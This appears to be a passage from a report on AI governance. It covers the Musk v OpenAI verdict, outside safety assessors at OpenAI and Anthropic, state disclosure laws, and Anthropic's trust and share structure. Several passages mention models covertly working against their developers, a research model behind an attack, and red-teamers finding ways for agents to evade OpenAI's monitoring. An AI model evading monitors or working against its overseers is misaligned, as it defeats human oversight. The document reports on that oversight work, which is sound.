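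In March 2025 she also declined to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. One commentator cited in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* said the obstacle was Musk's standing to sue, although another thought the judge seemed "very sympathetic" to his complaint. OpenAI completed the restructuring seven months later.

The trial began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyers said that OpenAI's leaders had treated the nonprofit like a "shell" after 2019. They also said that after Microsoft's $10 billion deal in 2023, the leaders had abandoned open source and safety to enrich investors and insiders. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. He also asked the judge to remove Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to dismantle the for-profit company, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses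 all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever and that Musk had donated without conditions. They said he had supported a for-profit arm himself and had fallen out with the others because he could not control it. They also argued that he had sued too late and that his efforts to hire away OpenAI's staff should disqualify him.

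On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had waited too long to bring his two remaining claims against OpenAI and its founders, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust failed too.

### What the verdict decided

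Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, counted from the date he knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. He filed in August 2024, so that claim was late if that date fell before August 2021. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

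Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he did not discover how much until 2023. He had some support for this, because Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the cap on investors' profits or told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all its assets out of the nonprofit. In January she had thought the dispute close enough to need a trial, but the jurors rejected Musk's account.

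The jurors found that Musk had known of the conduct he complained about, but they did not decide whether it was lawful or whether OpenAI had broken its duty to the mission. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, nevertheless took the verdict as proof that Musk's account consisted of "stories, not facts", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. Musk called the ground for the decision a "calendar technicality" and insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). He was right that the court had not ruled on the merits, but this also means it did not find that they had stolen anything. Time limits also serve a purpose here, because investors and staff had relied for years on the structure he wanted to undo.

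Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. By late May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase about antitrust claims, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding in this case. An appeal could also make things worse for other donors, because OpenAI could defend its victory by arguing that Musk never had standing, and a ruling on that ground would carry far more weight than Gonzalez Rogers's January order.

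The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a claim of this kind. If Musk was right about the 2019 transfer of assets but sued too late, Bonta would still have had time to sue. He is unlikely to do so, given his decision not to oppose the restructuring.

### What came out in testimony and documents

In federal litigation, each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath before trial. Musk's lawyers used this power to obtain evidence that neither attorney general had published. The January order describes much of that evidence.

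Some of the evidence concerned money and assets. After OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. OpenAI publicly described investors' returns as capped, but the subsidiary's cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in profits only after investors had received that much. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on its first $1 billion. The limit on the $10 billion it agreed to invest in 2023 began at $60 billion and was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025, doubling about every four years. Outsiders who knew only that profits were capped could not have known how little the cap might leave for the charity.

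Other documents showed that Altman told Microsoft in 2018 about plans for a commercial venture, and that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in an email whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew. They also showed that in February 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that partly aimed to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". OpenAI did not announce a plan to end the nonprofit's control until December 2024, so for nearly three years a major investor knew of an idea that the public, the charity's beneficiary, had not heard about.

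Brockman's private notes from 2017 attracted the most attention. Soon after he and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In another note he asked what would "take me to $1B". He testified at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, but at that stage she had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk. The notes could also be the thoughts of someone considering several options and doubting one of them.

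The suit gave the public a detailed but lopsided history. A rival's lawyers chose which documents to pursue, and most of the evidence concerned the years before 2024. Kolter's testimony was a rare exception, explaining how OpenAI's present safeguards work. Before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers let both sides keep many passages secret, and large parts of OpenAI's motion are blacked out. She said she would reconsider if the documents became trial exhibits. A case that settles before trial may therefore leave the public with much less information.

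Bonta could have demanded much of the same material, but he would not have had to publish it. Now that he has sued OpenAI over this year's safety incidents, he can use the same procedures Musk used, and any trial would put some of the evidence on the public record.

### A competitor acting for the public

Musk started xAI about a year and a half before he sued. OpenAI called him a "frustrated commercial competitor" and described the case as part of an "ongoing pattern of harassment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. If he had won everything he asked for, OpenAI's nonprofit would have received a huge sum, but one of xAI's leading rivals would also have lost its top executives and corporate structure.

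A bad motive does not make a claim false, and competitors have some advantages as plaintiffs. They understand the industry and can afford to litigate. OpenAI's motion alone lists eight lawyers from two firms, which suggests what an ordinary donor would face. But a private plaintiff can also abandon a case or settle it for something that doesn't benefit the public. A competitor might, for example, give up a valid claim about the mission in exchange for a commercial license. The attorney general can also settle on poor terms, but can't keep the proceeds.

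The case was also slow. Musk first sued 27 months before the verdict, and OpenAI finished its restructuring while he waited for trial. Lawsuits can work reasonably well for claims about money and assets, which a court can order a defendant to return years later. They are much less useful when a safety committee has approved a dangerous model, because by the time a court rules, the model will have been in use for a long time or replaced.

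### Whether to let more people sue

Supporters of wider standing argue that leaving enforcement to attorneys general is a weak alternative, because they have few staff for supervising charities and the people who would benefit from OpenAI's mission are too numerous and scattered to organize. The court in *Holt* gave similar practical reasons and found no policy against "supplementing the Attorney General's power". The Restatement adds that donors should be able to expect charities to respect the purpose of their gifts.

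The argument is especially strong when the attorney general has already made a deal with the charity. Jesse Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreements. If the attorneys general agreed to weaken the safety terms, California's memorandum would give members of the public no right to contest the change in court.

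Opponents, like the court in *Holt*, worry that lawsuits will be used to harass charities. The court wanted to protect charities from suits by the general public, and was less worried about suits by trustees because they are few and already responsible for the charity. Donors are also few, but they don't have that responsibility. A rule that favors them gives the most influence to people who can afford large gifts, and a donor might enforce one condition at the expense of the wider mission.

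Broad standing could also discourage an AI company's guardians from making the cautious decisions they are there to make, because "benefit humanity" is vague enough to support a lawsuit against caution. If the Safety and Security Committee delayed a model that could help doctors, a donor with money in the company could sue, arguing that the delay deprived patients of a benefit. Even if the committee won easily, it might become more reluctant to order the next delay.

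Letting more people sue would also achieve little unless they had more information. Someone who has never seen the committee's records would struggle to write a convincing complaint about its decisions. Musk had founded the organization and had years of emails with its leaders, and he still needed the court's help to find out where its assets had gone.

### Leave from the attorney general or a court-appointed representative

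Relator suits already offer a compromise. A private person does the work and usually pays for it, while the attorney general must approve the case before it begins and can end it. These suits would help most with narrow, provable breaches. For example, if OpenAI has failed to publish its annual report, a campaign group could sue over that at little cost to the state.

But this route depends on the attorney general, whose inaction may be the problem. When Musk applied, Bonta had good reason to keep a competitor from speaking for the public, but he was also examining OpenAI's restructuring himself and may not have wanted another litigant involved. If attorneys general had to publish their reasons for refusing leave, outsiders could judge which consideration had mattered. A court could also review refusals, at least when the proposed suit concerned an agreement that the attorney general had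 signed.

A court could instead appoint an independent lawyer to represent the public, much as it can appoint someone to enforce a purpose trust. The judge could exclude anyone with a stake in the company or a competitor, order the charity to pay the lawyer's fees, and grant access to confidential records. In *Musk v. Altman*, the lawyer could have taken over the charitable trust claim and left Musk to pursue his own grievances. Legislators would probably have to authorize this and decide whether a donor's delay should count against the public. Under the present rules, the jury considered only when Musk had known enough to sue, although any money the court awarded would have gone to the charity.

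The representative would need someone to bring the problem to court, and a lawyer paid by the hour has little reason to finish quickly. A judge could limit both risks by appointing a representative only after a donor, director or campaigner had presented specific evidence, and by setting a budget and a list of questions to answer. Appointing one would be excessive for routine breaches, where getting the attorney general's permission to sue would be cheaper. The case for a representative is stronger when the attorney general has approved the disputed arrangement, since an official is unlikely to authorize a serious challenge to his own agreement.

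## Outside assessors and required audits

Musk's lawsuit revealed useful facts about OpenAI, but years after most of the events. Directors need such facts while they can still act on them. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) serve part-time and presumably learn most of what they know about a model from the managers who want to release it. Outside assessors, specialists who test a company's models or examine its safety work, could give the directors and the public a second source of information.

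AI companies have worked with assessors for several years, mostly by letting them test a model from outside shortly before its release. Such testing would not have caught the failure behind the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's internal tests. Assessors have also had limited freedom to tell anyone what they found.

### What assessors could publish before the pilots

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that let assessors publish only what the company had approved in writing. The contracts treated the assessors' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI said that it checked publications for secrets and factual errors, and that no payment depended on the results. Still, a company with such a contract could block an unwelcome finding, and the assessor might not be free to disclose that the company had done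 so.

Outside assessors have had some influence. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, outside reviewers examined its method for estimating how much damage a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI changed the method in response, listed the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, warned in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text (METR, 2026). In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. One is that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a flaw that hackers could exploit, as long as the delay has an end date.

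### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

That same month Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. On September 12 Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research group GovAI, argued that such assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disagreements.

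On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups that would start with pilots. The details below come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Announced arrangements |
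|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
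| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Goodfire's job is mainly to help OpenAI debug its training, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. Transluce's job is closer to what a director needs, because a director who sees only the company's test results cannot tell whether the tests are any good.

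Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, the written reasoning of the models it studies, selected internal tests and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe, but it says this is not comparable to employee-level access. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which is an improvement on a contract whose terms were confidential.

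The limits on talking to staff are more troubling. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

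The confirmation rule would protect OpenAI from false rumors, which is reasonable. But an engineer who knows that a team has been skipping a safety test may never speak to Apollo if managers have to hear about the conversation first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

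OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Employees can also use an anonymous complaint line, which OpenAI has run since April 2024, and the company's policy recognizes their right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general's office. These routes work best for someone who already suspects a violation. An assessor's interviews could also reach people who know an important fact but don't realize it matters.

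In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack. Korbak later called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, the dismissals could discourage other employees from being frank with assessors.

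### Who receives the findings

Transluce will report to both OpenAI's management and the SSC. Management receives the draft first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. The SSC receives the unredacted findings. Disputes about access or redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and can then go to executives and the SSC. If that fails, Transluce can approach the SSC directly.

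This could make a big difference to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two committee members who don't sit on the company's board. They will have a detailed account of OpenAI's tests, and managers cannot edit it. But the terms do not require the SSC to respond to the findings or to delay a model because of them. The committee could follow the example of the gpt-oss review and record which recommendations it accepted and why it rejected the rest.

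The committee's role is less obvious in the other three arrangements. OpenAI has named its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, while Apollo's announced results are public reports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The findings could at least carry weight if they went to the people who can halt a release.

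The public will get less information than the SSC. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a conclusion just because it is unfavorable, but it can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports it. Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models. Under that rule, a public report in July 2026 would have had to leave out the research model that was the main cause of the Hugging Face attack.

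Within three weeks of the pilot's announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the full assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and an attempt to influence decisions during continuing talks. Nightingale judged the access too narrow to assess the claims that OpenAI had asked Apollo to examine. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, EconoTimes, 2026).

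Chen may be right that OpenAI planned to widen the access later. But negotiating access can take up much of a four-month assessment, and the company being assessed controls the outcome. The SSC could settle this sort of dispute, though neither Faisal nor EconoTimes mentions the committee.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, starting with the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic writes a report arguing that a particular risk is low, and METR judges whether the evidence supports the argument. For its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and examined what Anthropic had cut from the public version.

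In May, METR (2026) was more critical. It reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI systems taking over AI research, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its question wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. The February report also depended heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave it out.

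On November 5, 2026, METR followed up with *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

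This is the best evidence so far that outside access can correct what a company tells its readers. Someone who had read only the August report would have underestimated how quickly Anthropic's models were changing, and so overestimated how much time a board might have to prepare for the next model. Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR the data that led to the criticism.

On November 10 Anthropic announced in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR had measured an acceleration that was already happening, but only on well-specified tasks, so its finding doesn't flatly contradict Anthropic's statement. The timing doesn't prove that METR's work caused the announcement.

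Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. The redactions leave outside readers with an estimate they can't check, so they have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. METR is more disinterested than Anthropic, but another specialist with the same data might have reached a different conclusion. Anthropic could partly address this without publishing anything more, by giving a second assessor the full evidence and sharing both assessors' opinions with its directors.

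Outside assessors given access have also found problems at OpenAI. In October 2026 METR reported on three weeks of tests in which two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid detection. They also learned that when the tests began, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. It now does so for its most capable models.

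A developer can invite METR to assess it one year and not the next, and can choose which systems to show. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tried to limit that selection by assessing whole companies instead of single models. The companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI, and METR wrote each of them a private report. But they took part voluntarily and decided which non-public facts the public report could include.

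### What state laws add

Three states have passed laws that make some disclosure compulsory for large developers of advanced models.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
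| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 |

These laws mostly require developers to give information to the public and to state officials. Under SB 53, large developers must also give California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models. These summaries cover the kind of activity that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but California does not require them to hire any.

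SB 53 does have one provision that involves directors. Large developers must give employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks an anonymous way to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. At least once a quarter, the company must share these reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. A manager therefore cannot lawfully keep such a warning from the whole board.

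The rule applies to the developer's own directors, who are not always the people guarding the mission. At Anthropic, the reports would go to the company's board and not necessarily to the trustees who elect most of it. At OpenAI, they would go to the operating company's board, and Kolter should also see them because the 2025 agreements entitle him to everything that board receives. The rule also depends on an employee noticing a danger and deciding to report it.

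Illinois's audits could be more systematic. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), described SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A company will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny by declining to invite assessors. How much the audits reveal will depend on the standard auditors use. If they test a company only against its own published framework, the company partly sets that standard. OpenAI's newer framework, for example, mostly covers models that outsiders can use. Whatever the law requires, a board could insist on seeing the auditor's full report and meeting the auditor without managers present.

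### Who should choose and pay the assessor

OpenAI chose the assessors for its pilots, and it can reject individual members of Transluce's team over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce is taking no payment, which removes one source of pressure, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. But a research group may value access more than a fee, and only the company can grant that access. Transluce intends to do a broader assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, so it has a reason to stay on good terms until then. Apollo's public complaint shows that an assessor can resist this pressure, at some risk to its future access.

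Commercial ties can go beyond fees. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's rules for the pilots include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually stop people from moving directly between an assessor and the company it assesses. Such rules suit an employee changing jobs better than a possible sale of the whole firm.

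The SSC could hire assessors itself, as already happens in financial auditing. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors at each American listed company, rather than the chief executive, has had to appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. The OpenAI Foundation could easily afford to do the same for safety, and an assessor who wanted to keep the job would have to satisfy the committee. This is probably the best arrangement for testing models, but it would work badly for judging the committee, because the committee would be choosing its own examiner.

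A state agency could judge both managers and directors more independently. According to Faisal, OpenAI has argued against public oversight by saying that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. That objection is reasonable if officials would run the tests themselves, but much weaker if they would choose qualified specialists to do so at the company's expense. The agency would still need enough knowledge to recognize a poor report, and it could come under political pressure to be lenient with a large local employer.

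Assigning assessors at random would stop companies from picking a lenient one. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues tested this idea with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal pollution as legal. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

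The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that the lottery alone made the difference. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than judging whether a model might deceive its developers. A lottery needs a large pool of auditors, but few groups can currently do this work, and a company would have good reason to worry about giving its most sensitive secrets to a stranger. A state could start by drawing the Illinois auditors at random from an approved list, while still appointing embedded assessors, because their work requires more trust.

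### What became of ethics boards and citizen boards

Some proposals from 2023 would have given outsiders a permanent role in decisions. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier discussed whether such a board should sit inside or outside the company, who should appoint its members and whether its decisions should be binding. The precedents were discouraging. Google canceled an outside AI ethics council in 2019, little more than a week after announcing it. In 2022 most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for a Taser-armed drone despite the board's objections.

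Aviv Ovadya argued in *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (2023) for assemblies of ordinary citizens, chosen by lot, to deliberate on important decisions about AI. Members would have no career or investment to protect, although they would rely heavily on whoever briefed them. Companies adopted a much milder version. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to test ways of collecting public views on how its models should behave, and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a model. These projects gave the public some influence over what chatbots say but no power over company directors.

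OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, which makes it closer to what supporters of ethics boards wanted, but no outsider appoints its members. Interest has since moved from giving outsiders a vote to giving them access. Reuel, for example, also co-wrote GovAI's 2026 paper on embedded assessments.

### Checking the model and checking the directors

Nearly all of this work examines models or the systems that managers have built around them. METR can establish that an agent could evade OpenAI's monitoring, but it would need different records to establish whether the SSC knew, what the committee asked and whether it acted. How safe a model turns out to be is not a reliable measure of the directors' care, because they can approve a safe model without reading the evidence or a harmful one after careful review.

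Delaware law expects a board to keep itself informed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a stockholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for learning about food safety, the most important risk in its business. Directors who make no good-faith effort to set up such a system, or who knowingly ignore its warnings, can be personally liable. An assessor's report to the board therefore also keeps directors who have received it from later pleading ignorance.

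The standard is low, however, and a court applies it only after something has gone wrong. An annual review could hold OpenAI's directors to a higher one. A reviewer appointed by an attorney general could compare the SSC's minutes with the company's incident log. For the Hugging Face attack, this would show when staff saw each warning sign and when the committee heard of it. For each release, the reviewer would check that committee members had the test results in time to read them and had recorded their reasons for approval.

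WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal was similar, but it happened only once. Reviewers with a regular appointment could compare one year with the next. They would also need to redact less, because competitors can't learn how to train a model from the date a committee received a warning.

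## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has never been a charity, so it has no agreements with California and Delaware like the ones OpenAI made. Its founders relied on five trustees to hold its directors to its mission. For three years outsiders could barely judge the trust, because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. The company published the agreement with its stock market filing on October 26, 2026. Its terms give ordinary investors less power over the trustees than critics had feared, but give the founders and employees more.

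### What the trustees can do

The trust has the same purpose as the company. Anthropic explained in 2023 that the trustees must ensure that the company responsibly balances stockholders' returns, the interests of people it affects and its public benefit. This purpose does not require them to put safety first. They may consider lost sales when they judge a model's safety, which members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee are not allowed to do.

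The trustees' power comes from a single share of Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. The share pays its holder nothing and has no expiration date, according to Lichtenberg. At first the trust could choose one of five directors. It was to choose more of the board over time and as the company raised more money, which gave Anthropic a chance to fix an untested design before much depended on it.

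Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. Anthropic expected them to focus on extreme risks, for example by making sure its leaders test future models for catastrophic dangers instead of caring only about being first to market.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, so they don't lose money when a product is delayed.

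*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, gives the fullest account of the trustees' other rights. Trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse for reasons such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding work clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Trustees also receive advance notice of certain major actions. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops. For a transfer of shares with at least half the votes, an earlier version of the company's charter set the notice period at five calendar days (*Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*). The trustees could meet in that time, but they would hardly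 be able to find and elect new directors.

The trustees' right to request information matters more than their right to be notified, because they can use it to find problems that nobody has announced. METR found that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report understated how fast its models were improving, which is a good reason for trustees to ask for the underlying data. But they need to know enough about AI to recognize what is missing.

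The trustees can refuse approval directly in one situation. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that both the board and the trust must approve the risk report when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to dangers that other companies' systems already create. A company in a race will be tempted to make that argument, so this is a sensible place for a veto. However, managers can avoid the veto by defending the release on other grounds, and it exists only in a policy that Anthropic wrote for itself.

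### The charge that the trust was powerless

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), the trust's best-known critic, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked whether stockholders could take these powers away. Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, did not object to the powers themselves. Anthropic had said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but it had not said how large. If a few big investors could do it, the trustees would have to avoid upsetting them. Stein-Perlman added that stockholders might never need to vote, because the threat alone could keep the trustees from opposing them.

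He also suspected that Anthropic had not published the size of the majority because the terms would look bad, since it could easily have done so. He did not argue that the trustees should have as much power as possible, and he accepted that somebody might need to be able to step in if they went wrong.

Some reassuring details came out before the full terms were published. Anthropic told reporters in 2024 that Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, held no voting shares and would not count toward the majority. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a reading of the charter as it then stood, found that the Class T stock would last until the trust chose to convert it. In early October 2026, loops likewise found nothing in the latest charter that let stockholders override the trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Four days before the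 filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the trust agreement is now Exhibit 99.1 to the registration statement, and an agreement among the founders is Exhibit 99.2. Stein-Perlman was right that Anthropic could publish the terms without much harm to itself, but he was less accurate about where the danger lay.

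### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's listing created new voting rights relating to the trust. The table draws on Lichtenberg and on the registration statement Anthropic filed in October.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
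| F | A company that the seven co-founders own together | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for three directors | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors | None |

The trust chooses four directors but has no say in ordinary stockholder votes. The founders control 50.1% of those votes through Class F, which they cannot use to choose the trust's directors. Together, the two groups choose the whole board, so public stockholders normally have no power to choose directors.

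Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the controlling vote is cast. The founders decide this by majority. If no majority agrees, the vote splits in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, so a serious quarrel among the founders would give investors far more influence.

Class F ends once the jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The founders can also choose to give it up ten years after the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting on the filing. If the group shrank to three, two people could cast a majority of Anthropic's general votes.

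KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that after Class F ends, the directors will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. A hostile buyer could not then replace them all in one election. The directors would also still have to follow the public benefit provisions if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, but that legal duty would be a poor substitute for trustees who wanted to use it.

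### The seat that employees can decide

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, a majority, but it does not fully control one of them, which belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust picks someone for that seat, or tries to remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the question to a vote of employees, 凤凰网 reports. This is why Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

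The founders elect three directors and the trust freely chooses another three, so the designated director can decide any dispute in which each side votes as a bloc. The trust can rely on a majority only if that director agrees with it, or if employees would support it in a vote.

There is a reasonable case for involving employees. They know far more about Anthropic's models than the public does, and many chose the company because of its concern with safety. They could also stop a small group of trustees from doing something reckless. 凤凰网 cites TechCrunch's observation that the rule seems to formalize the power OpenAI's staff used in 2023 to bring Sam Altman back. A vote with known rules is better than a threat by 700 people to resign.

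But employees have a large financial interest in the company, and their careers depend on its managers. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for that job, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The exemption allows a senior manager to help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice.

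According to Rijo's account of the exhibits, employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival. This rule keeps competitors' staff from voting, but an employee who leaves for another laboratory over a safety dispute also loses any say in how the dispute is resolved.

### The failsafe after the listing

Morley and colleagues defend the failsafe as a precaution in a new kind of institution, because the trustees might misuse their power and stockholders need some protection if they do. The designers planned for the required majority to grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and developed more powerful technology. Anthropic expected the trustees to make most changes by agreement with either the board or the other stockholders.

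凤凰网 reports that after founder control ends, it will now take a vote by 85% of the common stockholders to end the trust, unless the trustees decide to give it up with the board's approval. It does not report whether the founders' Class F share would count in a vote held before then.

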